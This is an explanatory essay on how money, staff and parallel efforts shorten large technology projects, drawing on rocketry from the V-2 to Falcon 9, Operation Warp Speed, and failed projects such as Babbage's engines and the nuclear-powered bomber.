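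The large rocket that Dornberger specified in 1936 needed an engine with 55,000 pounds of thrust, but the biggest his team had built produced 3,300. The engine also had to shut off when the rocket's speed was within one part in a thousand of the target, and his engineers didn't know what an accelerometer looked like.

Many of the ideas were much older than the hardware. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky suggested pumping the propellants, cooling the engine with a circulating liquid, sensing direction with fast-spinning discs, and steering with a plate in the exhaust. He wrote that the job needed "a thousand times more work" than he had done. His paper had little influence abroad because nobody translated it until much later. The American physicist Robert Goddard repeated much of the theory independently, and the Germans saw only about a tenth of Goddard's patents.

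Better communication would have prevented some of this duplicated effort, but it probably wouldn't have saved many years. Dornberger believed that any skilled group working on the same problems under the same conditions would have found the same solutions. Getting those solutions to work took more resources than finding them.

### Inventors without a sponsor

Goddard launched the first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926. By 1930, small groups in the United States, Germany, the Soviet Union and elsewhere were working on rockets. According to Dornberger, they all had very little money and few of them realized how much they needed. In 1941 the theorist Hermann Oberth, who did not know about the German army's work, proposed a rocket with a range of 200 miles and asked for $10,000 to develop it. The army spent 300 million marks, or about $120 million at the 1940 exchange rate, on building and running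 its research centre for a rocket of similar range. Oberth, one of the world's leading experts on rockets, had underestimated the cost by a factor of more than ten thousand.

Experts could also be far too pessimistic. In 1931 a German army official reported that a liquid-fuel rocket could never leave the ground, because a test engine produced 60 pounds of thrust and weighed 400 pounds with its tanks. The report almost ended the programme. It accurately described the existing hardware but was a poor guide to what a larger and better engine could do.

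Dornberger doubted that private industry or a civilian government department would have spent hundreds of millions on something with no profit in sight. The German army had an unusual reason to be interested, because the Treaty of Versailles restricted its other weapons but did not mention rockets. The army hired its own engineers because it wanted secrecy and no suitable company wanted the work.

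### The V-2

The programme began with four people at an army proving ground near Berlin, including Wernher von Braun, a student who later led rocket development for NASA. Their first engine test, just before Christmas 1932, destroyed the test stand. They were more interested in space than in weapons, but in January 1936 Dornberger's superior told him he would have to prove the rocket's military value to get more money. Two months later Dornberger specified a weapon with twice the range of the Paris Gun and a hundred times its explosive load.

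The army moved the work to Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1937. About 300 people worked there at first and about 17,000 in 1943. The missile, later called the V-2, made its first successful long flight in October 1942, on the third attempt. On 20 June 1944, a V-2 fired straight up became the first man-made object to reach space.

Testing was slow because a failure in any small part could destroy the missile, and until late 1943 the engineers had no equipment to report what happened in flight. In one long series of tests, 10% of the missiles fell back onto the launch site, 20% exploded on the way up, and 40% broke up two or three miles above the ground after an otherwise normal flight. Engineers did not discover until the last months of the war that vibration was disturbing a relay and loosening pipe fittings, and that the missile's skin was failing as it re-entered the atmosphere.

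Dornberger's account leaves out the concentration camp prisoners and other forced labourers who built the missiles, many of whom died. After the war the engineers blamed Hitler and the SS, but according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville, historians have found documents showing that the engineers themselves asked for prisoners. Arthur Rudolph, the chief production engineer, recommended camp labour in April 1943. In August, after British bombers attacked Peenemünde, von Braun chaired a meeting that recommended using prisoners to build the missiles underground. Prisoners from Buchenwald then dug the tunnels for the factory, according to the university's *Historical Background*.

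The V-2's engine shut off at about 3,600 miles an hour, or 1.6 km/s, which is about a fifth of orbital speed. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, each kilogram had only about one twenty-fourth of the energy needed for orbit. Germany spent as large a share of its output on the V-2 as the United States did on the Manhattan Project, but a short-range missile needed no more speed than this.

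### From missiles to Sputnik

Both superpowers built on the V-2 after the war, but the United States was slow at first to develop long-range missiles. Vannevar Bush said in December 1945 that he did not think anybody in the world knew how to land a rocket on a city 3,000 miles away. In 1948 the aircraft company Convair flew three test rockets that improved on the V-2. Their outer walls also served as propellant tanks, their nose cones could separate, and their engines swivelled to steer. The V-2 had steered with vanes in the exhaust, which reduced its thrust by up to 17%. The Air Force still stopped paying for the work because guidance was too inaccurate, according to Invention & Technology's *Heating Up The Cold War*.

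Progress in bomb design solved much of the guidance problem. Convair's 1951 plan for the Atlas missile called for as many as seven engines to carry an 8,000-pound bomb to within 1,500 feet of its target. By September 1953 weapons specialists expected a half-megaton bomb to weigh only 1,500 pounds. With that bomb, Atlas could use three engines and weigh little more than a third as much as planned. The bomb could also destroy a city from two or three nautical miles away, so the required accuracy was much easier to achieve. In March 1954 the Air Force ordered the greatest possible effort on Atlas, "with no limitation as to funding". The government soon added three more missile programmes, partly as insurance.

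A better warhead had thus made the missile easier to build, even though it had nothing to do with rocketry. But missiles designed for heavier warheads were more useful as space launchers. Soviet engineers designed their first intercontinental missile, the R-7, to carry a very heavy bomb of about five tonnes. This made it larger than later Soviet missiles needed to be, and its extra lifting power made it an excellent satellite launcher.

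The R-7 failed on its first flight, in May 1957, and on another in July. It flew its full range on 21 August and again on 7 September. On 4 October, just over six weeks after the first full-range flight, a modified R-7 launched Sputnik. In August 1955, a month after the United States announced its satellite plans, a Soviet commission had approved a satellite of about one tonne. That satellite wasn't ready, so the engineers launched the much simpler Sputnik first.

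Launching a satellite was in some ways easier than building an intercontinental missile. A warhead re-enters the atmosphere at up to 16,000 miles an hour, with enough energy to vaporize five times its own weight in iron, so it needs a special nose cone. The dummy warhead on the R-7's August flight broke up on its way down. Sputnik only had to stay up and transmit a radio signal, and it didn't have to hit a target. Once a government had paid for an intercontinental missile, reaching orbit required little more.

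The American record mostly supports this. Von Braun's group launched the first American satellite at the end of January 1958 on a rocket based on an army missile. But the official American satellite project, Vanguard, used its own rocket, which was not a weapon. Its first launch attempt failed in December 1957, and it reached orbit the following March. By the mid-1950s, therefore, a satellite programme with its own rocket could succeed almost as soon as one that used a missile, though Vanguard's engineers benefited from the military and research rockets of the previous decade.

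### How early could a satellite have flown?

In 1903, a sponsor of orbital flight would have had to fund the development of much more than rockets. Light alloys and electronics were at an early stage, and engineers had little experience with flight at any speed. By about 1930, fewer technologies were missing and most of those were specific to rockets, so a sponsor could have begun paying for them then.

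The actual programmes give some idea of the time required. The Germans took ten years to get from four people and a test stand to a working V-2, although they had a large staff for only the last five. The Soviet government fully approved the R-7 in 1954, and it flew three years later. Together that is about thirteen years of development, and the larger engines and better guidance that Soviet teams worked on between the two would have added a few more. A government that began in 1930, spent on a wartime scale and aimed at orbit throughout could probably have launched a satellite in the second half of the 1940s.

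On this estimate, waiting for background technology took about 27 of the 54 years, and development took between fifteen and twenty. The remaining ten or so passed because nobody with enough money wanted to reach orbit. This division is uncertain because a programme in the 1940s would have lacked some of the electronics that other wartime projects produced, and test failures take time to understand however large the budget.

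Germany used much of its wartime spending on rockets to manufacture thousands of V-2s instead of developing a larger rocket, so its failure to reach orbit does not show that spending the money on development would have failed. Dornberger's planners had been sketching intercontinental missiles and launchers for space stations since the late 1930s, but he stopped that work in the autumn of 1943 because the V-2 still had too many faults. A few months later, the Gestapo arrested von Braun and two colleagues for talking too much about space travel.

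### What a new launcher costs

The private company SpaceX spent about $90 million developing its first rocket, Falcon 1, which carried small payloads. Falcon 1 reached orbit in September 2008 on its fourth launch, after three failures with three different causes (Foust 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). The German army spent roughly $1.7 billion in 2006 money at Peenemünde, nearly twenty times as much, on a rocket with a fifth of the speed. The wartime exchange rate makes this comparison very rough, but it suggests that the cost of developing a launcher had halved at least every fifteen years or so. Rocket Lab, which was founded in New Zealand, later spent about $100 million developing its small Electron launcher, which reached orbit in January 2018.

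Falcon 9 is a much larger rocket. SpaceX gave its development cost as just over $300 million, spread over four years and seven months, in a statement carried by SpaceNews. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) used a cost model to estimate what the same rocket would have cost under different ways of working:

| Estimate for Falcon 9 | Cost in 2010 dollars |
|---|---|
| First estimate, traditional NASA approach | $3,977 million |
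| First estimate, more commercial approach | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate, NASA covers costs and pays a fee | $1,383 million |
| Revised estimate, fixed price | $443 million |

Most of the gap disappeared when NASA's staff visited SpaceX and corrected the model's inputs, though people often quote the first figure as evidence that private companies are more than ten times as efficient. The staff had classed some structural weight as electronics and underestimated how much of the rocket came from Falcon 1 and from hardware already on sale. With these and other corrections, the estimate for traditional contracting fell by about $2.6 billion, even though it now covered two test rockets instead of one.

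The $940 million difference between the two revised estimates is a better measure of how much organization affects cost. About half of it comes from costs that the fixed-price estimate leaves out, such as the contractor's fee and a reserve for problems. The other half comes from assumptions about management, mainly that NASA would not supervise the work closely or keep changing its requirements. When both estimates cover the same costs, better organization therefore roughly halves the total. This is still a model estimate, and according to a separate NASA presentation, the model's database contained no commercial projects.

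SpaceX attributed its low costs to its small workforce, efficient use of facilities and reluctance to buy from subcontractors. It estimated that every dollar it sent outside the company really cost three to five dollars, because of other firms' overheads and profits.

Better background technology also helped, though propulsion had changed much less than guidance. The National Research Council's *From Earth to Orbit* (1992) found that the liquid propulsion technology in American launchers was still rooted in the 1960s. Falcon 9 burns kerosene and liquid oxygen, as the R-7 did, so its engines did not depend on a new kind of propulsion. For guidance, the 1992 report predicted that solid-state components would be lighter, tougher and cheaper. By the time SpaceX began work, ordinary computers had also made design and simulation far cheaper.

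SpaceX inherited a great deal of knowledge as well. Its Merlin engine used a type of fuel injector developed for the Apollo lunar lander, and some of its staff had worked on earlier rockets. NASA also paid a few hundred million dollars towards Falcon 9 through its cargo programme, according to Zapata's *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements*. The rocket's low cost is good evidence that a well-run company could build a launcher cheaply in 2010, but much weaker evidence of what such a company could have done in 1960, before governments had paid to develop and test most of the methods SpaceX used.

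New companies elsewhere have also reached orbit with public help. The Indian company Skyroot did so in July 2026 on its first attempt, with testing support and technical advice from India's space agency, as INDIA New England News' *India Celebrates Vikram-1’s Successful Orbital Launch* reports. The German company Isar Aerospace reached orbit in September on its second attempt, eight years after its founding. The European Space Agency co-funded the rocket, according to its *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe*.

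### Who has reached orbit

By late 2026, fourteen countries had put a satellite into orbit with their own launcher, starting with the Soviet Union and most recently Germany. This count treats Russia and Ukraine as heirs to the Soviet programme and does not count them separately. It includes Britain, which launched one satellite on its own rocket in 1971 and then gave up the capability. The OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* gives a lower count, listing 12 economies or regions with their own launch capability.

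At least fourteen private companies had also reached orbit with rockets they developed. The American company Orbital Sciences was the first, in 1990, and SpaceX was the second, in 2008. The other twelve followed between 2018 and 2026, and five of them are Chinese.

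## How much time can extra money and people buy?

When a goal's prerequisites exist, or people know how to develop them, a sponsor can usually reach the goal sooner by spending more. But each month saved tends to cost more than the one before, and some steps take the same time whatever the budget. A *crash programme* spends much more than the cheapest plan would, to finish sooner. The American government ran the Manhattan Project and the Atlas missile project as crash programmes.

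In a 1962 book on weapons development, the economists Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer described three ways to finish a project sooner by spending more. A sponsor can assign more skilled people to the work, start later steps before earlier ones have finished, or try several approaches at once. All three have diminishing returns, though for different reasons.

### More people

Managers usually assign the most suitable people first, so later recruits tend to add less. A job can also be split into only a limited number of parts, and a larger team spends more of its time coordinating. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, which is 10 pairs in a team of five, 45 in a team of ten and 1,225 in a team of fifty.

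In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now known as Brooks's law. New programmers need time to learn the project, and the existing programmers have to take time away from their own work to teach them.

Recruits who would speed up a project if they joined early can delay it if they join near the end. Suppose that five programmers have four months of work left. Their manager adds five recruits, and nobody gets anything else done during a month of training. The ten of them then need two months for the remaining work, so they finish in three months instead of four. If the original team had only two months of work left, the recruits would save no time, because the larger team would need one month for training and another for the work.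 If coordination also took a quarter of everyone's time after training, the larger team would finish about ten days later than the original five would have.

*Familiar Metric Management*, published by QSM, a company that sells project-estimation software, compares large and small programming teams. On medium-sized projects, the large teams took 8.9 months on average and the small teams 9.1, but the large teams' products had many more defects. Managers may have given the harder projects to larger teams, which would hide some of the benefit of extra staff. Still, the large teams finished only about a week sooner, which is very little for the additional salaries.

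### Starting the next step early

A company can start building a factory while its engineers are still testing the product. This saves months if the tests go well, but wastes some of the factory if they show that the design must change.

Suppose a company needs 12 months each for testing and construction, and construction costs $10 million a month. Starting construction six months early saves six months, provided the remaining tests don't change the design. If there is a one in four chance that they do, the average saving is 4.5 months and the average waste is $15 million. Starting both steps together could save 12 months, but the company would know much less about its design. If that raises the chance of a change to three in four, the average saving falls to three months and the average waste rises to $90 million. Too much overlap can therefore save less time than moderate overlap and cost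 more.

In ambitious projects the design usually changes. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) drew on about fifty case studies of military research by the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. Of 24 weapon programmes begun after the Second World War, only three kept their first choice of engine, and nine were associated with three or more engines at some point. Aircraft makers designed airframes around engines that did not exist yet, and in a closer study of six fighters, five airframes needed extensive modification.

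Klein also looked at a dozen airborne radar programmes. In ten of them, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. The principles were well known and most of the later problems concerned reliability, so understanding the science was not enough to make early commitments safe.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Parallel paths let developers learn which design is good before spending most of the money. Scherer retells a numerical example from the economist Richard Nelson, also at RAND. An air force wants a new fighter and can choose among several designs that look equally promising. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the tests show the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and it will still work but needs another $100 million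 and 50 months.

With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90

and the expected time in months is

20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58

If the air force builds two prototypes at once, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. It develops only one design after the tests, and chooses a good one if it can. The expected cost and time are then

20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88

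20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million in later development, so the faster plan is also cheaper. With n prototypes the expected cost is 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ and the expected time is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ, which gives the following results:

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Price of each month saved by the last prototype |
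|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | less than nothing |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.6 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $4.8 million |

Each extra prototype costs the same but is less likely to make a difference, because one of the others has probably turned out well. Nelson assumed that the air force would pay $1 million to save a month, in which case it should build three. No number of prototypes could bring the expected time below 40 months, since even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 of development.

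Scherer points out that Nelson left out a slower option, which is to build one prototype at a time. The air force develops the first design if it is good. If it is poor, the air force drops it and tries another, up to a third, which it develops whatever the tests show. The expected cost is

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.24 × 50 + 0.36 × 10 + 0.144 × 50 + 0.216 × 100 = 80.4

The terms cover building the first prototype, developing the first design if it is good, building a second prototype if the first is poor, and so on, ending with the 21.6% chance that all three prototypes are poor. The air force builds an average of 1.96 prototypes, which takes 39.2 months. Development adds an average of 26.5 months, for a total of 65.7 months.

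This plan has the same chance of finding a good design as building three prototypes at once. Building them together saves about 19 months but costs $10.4 million more, or roughly $0.54 million for each month saved, so an air force in no hurry should build them one at a time.

How much a sponsor should spend to finish a month sooner depends on what the finished product is worth. Scherer objects to treating delay as a fixed cost, because a sponsor that finishes late loses the benefits it would have had in the meantime. Ignoring interest, the sponsor should keep paying to shorten the project until saving another month would cost more than a month's benefits are worth. A sponsor that expects large benefits should therefore pay for more parallel paths than one that expects small benefits, even if they face the same technical problem.

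### When another path stops paying

In Nelson's example a poor design still produces a fighter, but many approaches simply fail. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, gives a rule for such cases. Suppose that every approach costs M and fails with probability q, and that one success is worth B and makes further successes redundant. The Nth approach is useful only if the first N − 1 have all failed and it succeeds, so it adds an expected

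q^(N−1) × (1 − q) × B

A sponsor should keep adding approaches as long as the next one adds more expected value than it costs. If success is worth $100 million and each approach costs $5 million and has an independent 20% chance of working, seven approaches are worth paying for, with a 79% chance that at least one works. If success is worth twice as much, the number rises only to ten.

The sponsor also has to decide how many approaches to try at once. Scherer uses the case of ten approaches with a 20% chance each, which together have an 89% chance of producing a success. The table assumes that each takes one year and that the sponsor stops after any round with a success:

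| Plan | Expected number of approaches paid for | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One a year for up to ten years | 4.5 | 4.5 years |
| Two a year for up to five years | 5.0 | 2.5 years |
| Five a year for up to two years | 6.6 | 1.3 years |
| All ten in the first year | 10 | 1 year |

Trying two approaches a year instead of one saves two years and adds the cost of half an approach. Increasing the number from five a year to ten saves four months and adds the cost of more than three approaches. Scherer later calculated that when each trial has only a 1% chance of success, spreading the trials over two rounds is much more profitable than running them all at once, but a third and fourth round add little.

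Learning from failures strengthens the case for trying approaches in sequence, because later attempts have a better chance. The case for trying them in parallel is stronger when teams exchange ideas as they work, or when a second success would also be valuable, such as a second drug that suits different patients.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommends pursuing several approaches in parallel most strongly when the technical advance is large, the best approach is unclear, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The Manhattan Project's five routes to bomb material met the first two conditions but not the third, since its leaders built full-scale plants for several of the routes.

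### The critical path

A project's *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another, and its length is the shortest time the project can take. Suppose a rocket needs an engine that takes 24 months, a guidance system that takes 18 and a launch site that takes 12. If different teams work on all three at once, the rocket will be ready in 24 months.

If extra money shortens the engine work from 24 months to 15, the rocket will be ready in 18 months, because guidance is now the critical path. The project finishes only six months earlier, even though the engine work takes nine months less. Spending the same money on the launch site would not have shortened the project at all, because the engine would still have taken 24 months.

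This produces diminishing returns even if every chain is equally easy to shorten. Suppose each month cut from any chain costs $1 million. Shortening the project from 24 months to 18 costs $1 million for each month saved, since only the engine has to go faster. Going from 18 months to 12 costs $2 million for each month saved, because the sponsor has to speed up both the engine and guidance. Below 12 months, the sponsor has to speed up all three chains.

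A perfectly balanced plan with many equally long chains will usually finish late, even if the estimate for each chain is fair. If three independent chains each have an even chance of finishing within 12 months, the chance that all three do is one in eight.

### What the measurements show

Economists usually express the cost of finishing a project sooner as an *elasticity*, the percentage by which cost changes when the project's duration changes by 1%. If finishing 1% sooner raises the cost by 2%, the elasticity is −2, though writers often drop the minus sign. This elasticity is hard to measure because nobody runs the same project twice at different speeds.

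One solution is to ask the managers in charge. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues studied trade-off curves for 29 product innovations and calculated how quickly firms should have carried them out to maximize expected profit. They relied on managers' estimates, including estimates for schedules the managers had not followed.

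David Teece's 1977 study, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, covered 20 projects in which companies built factories abroad using American technology, and it also found that going faster cost more. Each percent of time saved raised costs by a larger percentage for large projects, for larger firms, and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially. The last result fits the theory, since overlapping steps and trying several approaches in parallel waste more effort when people know less about what will work.

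Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time Compression (Dis)Economies*, used far more data and found almost the opposite. They analysed 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and estimated that finishing a month earlier would have cut a project's cost by $6.3 million on average. Going faster would have raised the cost of only 12% of the projects.

The two findings can be reconciled. A slow project keeps paying for managers, offices and equipment, so there is a range in which finishing sooner is also cheaper. Bernard Schriever, the general who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Scherer and others in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was always the cheapest. Peck and Scherer's curve allows for such a range, and finishing sooner costs more only beyond it. Most of the oil and gas projects may have been slower than the cheapest plan. Or technical trouble may have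 made some of them both late and expensive, in which case hurrying them would have saved less than the estimate implies.

These projects also used mostly established technology, so they provide little evidence about how much it costs to hurry research. *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) covers research itself, with data from 4,294 completed projects that American defence contractors had started on their own initiative. The typical project lasted 1.4 years and employed about one professional.

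| Type of project | Number | Elasticity of total labour with respect to duration | Labour in a project that lasts twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 66 | 1.27 | 2.4 times as much |
| Applied research | 1,070 | 1.08 | 2.1 times |
| Development | 2,598 | 0.91 | 1.9 times |
| Concept studies | 560 | 0.87 | 1.8 times |

The elasticities are positive because longer projects are generally bigger. They come from comparing different projects, so a sponsor can't use them to estimate what it would cost to speed up a given project. They do show that longer research projects had more people working at a time, while longer development projects had fewer.

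Lichtenberg's data on forecasts are more useful for planning. Actual durations typically differed from the contractors' expectations by a factor of about 1.8 for basic research and 1.6 for development. With errors that large, a manager often can't tell in advance which chain of steps will be the critical path, or where extra money would save time.

Over several decades, a whole field can also become harder to advance. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years. With this rising recalcitrance, a fixed research budget buys less and less growth. Their measure counts each doubling as the same amount of progress,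 although later doublings add far more transistors. It also describes fields that have been advancing for decades, so it's a poor guide to a single project whose prerequisites have only just become available.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, combined all three ways of buying time. The government announced it on 15 May 2020, aiming to produce 300 million doses and have the first ones available by January 2021. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors.

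The programme supported six vaccines based on three technologies, so that a problem with one technology would not stop the rest. Some contain messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a viral protein. Others use a harmless virus to deliver the instructions, or contain the protein itself. The companies also overlapped steps that normally follow one another:

- They began large-scale manufacturing while clinical trials were still under way. In some cases the government bore the financial risk that a vaccine would fail and the doses would be useless.
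- They combined phases of the clinical trials or ran them at the same time.
- Some ran certain animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on existing data from other vaccines that used the same technology.

Every company ran the small early trials that check for safety and an antibody response. For the two vaccines authorized in December, researchers also monitored participants for about two months after the second dose. Extra money couldn't shorten that monitoring period, but it could shorten other parts of a trial, because a larger group of volunteers produces enough infections for a comparison sooner.

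The first Americans outside the trials received a COVID-19 vaccine on 14 December 2020. Vaccines usually take a decade or more to develop, but regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines within 12 months of the virus being identified, as *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* notes. Warp Speed doesn't account for the whole difference, since the first American trials had begun by the end of March, before the programme existed. It probably saved the most time in manufacturing, where companies would otherwise have waited for trial results before expanding production.

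Manufacturing still became the step that limited the schedule. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. GAO reports that there were too few suitable factories and trained workers. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had usually shipped within a week before the pandemic. The government gave vaccine suppliers priority over other customers, sped up visas for technicians who could install foreign equipment, and arranged to lend 16 military staff for quality control. At that stage, adding a few specialists could save more time than another large grant.

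Getting the vaccines even one month sooner could have been worth the $13 billion expense. One modelling study estimated that they prevented 14 to 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use, an average of more than a million a month. The comparison is loose because the money was American and the deaths were worldwide.

### What the money could not have bought in 2020

Much of the technology behind the mRNA vaccines was ready before COVID-19 appeared. *How Did We Get Here* traces the vaccines back to the discovery of mRNA in 1961. Researchers at Harvard made synthetic mRNA in 1982, and a French team produced the first mRNA vaccines in 1993. The molecule breaks down easily and needs help to get into cells. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* credits decades of work on stabilizing it and on lipid nanoparticles, the tiny fatty particles that carry it.

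BioNTech and Moderna, which developed the two vaccines authorized in December 2020, had also each worked for about ten years without a product on the market, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*. BioNTech lost about €180 million in 2019. Its investors were funding mRNA as an intermediate technology they hoped would be useful against cancer and other diseases. In 2020 it became background technology for a COVID-19 vaccine, a goal none of them had planned for. Older methods might also have produced a vaccine, so mRNA was a prerequisite for the fastest route but not for every route.

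The search for an HIV vaccine has had much more time. In 1984, soon after researchers identified the virus, the US health secretary Margaret Heckler said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later there was still no licensed vaccine, although researchers had tested several designs in large trials. The most encouraging result came from a trial in Thailand, reported in 2009, in which the vaccine reduced infections by about 31%.

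Most people recover from COVID-19, so vaccine designers knew the immune system could defeat the virus, and they could try to produce a similar response in advance. People almost never clear HIV without help, because the virus mutates very quickly, sugars shield much of its surface, and it inserts its genes into the patient's cells. Researchers have found antibodies that block many strains, but they lack the intermediate technology of a method for making a vaccine that reliably produces those antibodies.

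A missing piece of knowledge like this also undermines the calculation for parallel paths, which assumes that approaches fail independently. Suppose that six vaccines each have a 50% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all six fail is under 2%. But suppose that they all depend on the same theory about which immune response gives protection, and the theory has only a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, each vaccine has a 50% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none will work. The chance of at least one success is then just under 20%, and adding a hundred vaccines based on the same theory could not raise it above 20%. Basic research that led to a theory with a 40% chance of being right would double the chance of success.

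## Why have some large, well-funded projects failed?

A large project can fail because a prerequisite is missing, nobody understands the problem well enough, or a rival technology makes the goal pointless, or because of poor management and politics. Of five well-known failures and delays, controlled fusion and the American "war on cancer" best support the explanation of missing prerequisites, and Charles Babbage's calculating engines support it least. The American nuclear-powered aircraft and Japan's Fifth Generation computers also lacked important technology, but both had rivals that were improving faster.

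### Babbage's engines

The English mathematician Charles Babbage wanted a machine to calculate and print mathematical tables because handmade tables were full of errors. His Difference Engine No. 1 needed only addition. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences rise by 2 each time. A machine can find the next square by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25.

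Swade's *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* reports that the British government had spent £17,470 on Babbage's Difference Engine by 1834, enough to buy 22 steam locomotives. The engineer Joseph Clement had made about 12,000 of the 25,000 parts when he and Babbage fell out in 1833 over the cost of moving the workshop. The government withdrew from the project in 1842. Babbage's more famous Analytical Engine, which he had conceived by 1834, would have been a general-purpose computer that read its programs from punched cards. It never had comparable funding, and Babbage never seriously tried to build it at full size.

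Many histories blame Victorian machining for Babbage's failure to complete his first Difference Engine. Swade, a curator at London's Science Museum, tested this by leading the construction of Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler design that Babbage drew in the late 1840s. His colleagues measured parts from the first engine and found that Clement, who made them, could produce copies of a part that matched to within two thousandths of an inch. The 4,000-part calculating section of No. 2 cost just under £300,000 and completed its first full calculation in November 1991. The museum added the printer in 2002, according to Science Museum Group's *Difference Engine No.2*.

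The experiment showed that the design was sound once the team had fixed a few mistakes, such as a carrying mechanism that Babbage had drawn the wrong way round. It also showed that Victorian engineers could make individual parts precisely enough, but it is weaker evidence that they could have finished the machine at an acceptable price. The museum used modern machines to make the many identical parts, and its engineers still had to adjust them to within a few thousandths of an inch. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* explains that the engineers also had to choose the tolerances, materials and manufacturing methods, because Babbage's drawings left them out.

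Two Swedes, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, completed a smaller and cruder difference engine in 1843 with simple hand tools and a primitive lathe. Since the tools of the time were good enough for a machine of that kind, Babbage's dispute with Clement and the loss of government support probably hurt his project more than any missing technology did. The Analytical Engine was far more complicated, and nobody has built a complete one. General-purpose automatic calculators became practical in the 1940s, when their builders could use telephone relays, parts from office machines and then vacuum tubes. A lack of cheap components may well have made the Analytical Engine too hard to build in Babbage's time, but we can't tell from the later success of Difference Engine No. 2, which was a much simpler machine.

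### The nuclear-powered aircraft

From 1946 to 1961 the United States tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could reach any target in the world without refuelling. The programme had cost about $1,040 million by June 1961, according to a 1963 GAO audit. The programme never built a prototype, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

The reactor had to be hot enough to drive jet engines and light enough to fly with its shielding. In 1948 a review group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw a strong probability of success if the government supplied enough money and skilled people. A small reactor at Oak Ridge reached the temperatures that jet engines need in 1954, and by January 1961 General Electric had run two jet engines on the ground on nuclear heat alone.

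The reactor was the hardest part of building a nuclear-powered aircraft, but it received little of the money. In July 1959 Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, complained that only a very small fraction of the roughly $900 million spent had gone towards a high-performance reactor. Most had gone on short cuts to an early flight, including buildings, turbines, and radiation tests on tyres and oils. York thought that even an aircraft that could "just barely fly" was still at least four years away.

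The programme also had eight successive objectives between April 1952 and March 1961, including an early test flight, a supersonic bomber and basic work on reactors. The National Security Council decided to eliminate the programme in April 1953, but by November 1954 the Air Force considered it urgent again. These changes left about $17 million worth of facilities almost unused, including two bridges on an unfinished road to a laboratory that was never built.

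Meanwhile, ballistic missiles had become a better way to reach distant targets. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, when a first experimental flight would still have cost at least another $1 billion. The aircraft was late because it lacked a suitable reactor, and the government had little reason to wait for it once it had missiles. Reactors have improved since then, but no country has flown a crewed nuclear-powered aircraft, so the lack of demand probably mattered as much as the lack of technology. In October 2025 Russia announced that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had flown 14,000 km, but a missile has no crew to shield from radiation.

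### The Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to develop computers that could reason with knowledge as well as process data. It invested about ¥54 billion over 11 years, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to about $417 million and reports a staff of around 100 young engineers. They used logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They built five models of a machine that ran such programs on many processors at once, up to 512 in one model.

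The computer scientist John McCarthy predicted the outcome fairly accurately in *Reason*'s *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He had little doubt that the engineers could build the parallel machines, but he thought common-sense reasoning, one of the project's larger goals, needed basic discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited the project, he learned that no one was working on common sense.

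The Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) machines worked, and *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) credits the project with demonstrating enormous gains from parallel processing. But the machines were not commercially competitive. According to *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992), most foreign researchers considered this the project's main failure. Ordinary microprocessors were improving every year, so few customers had reason to buy a specialized machine.

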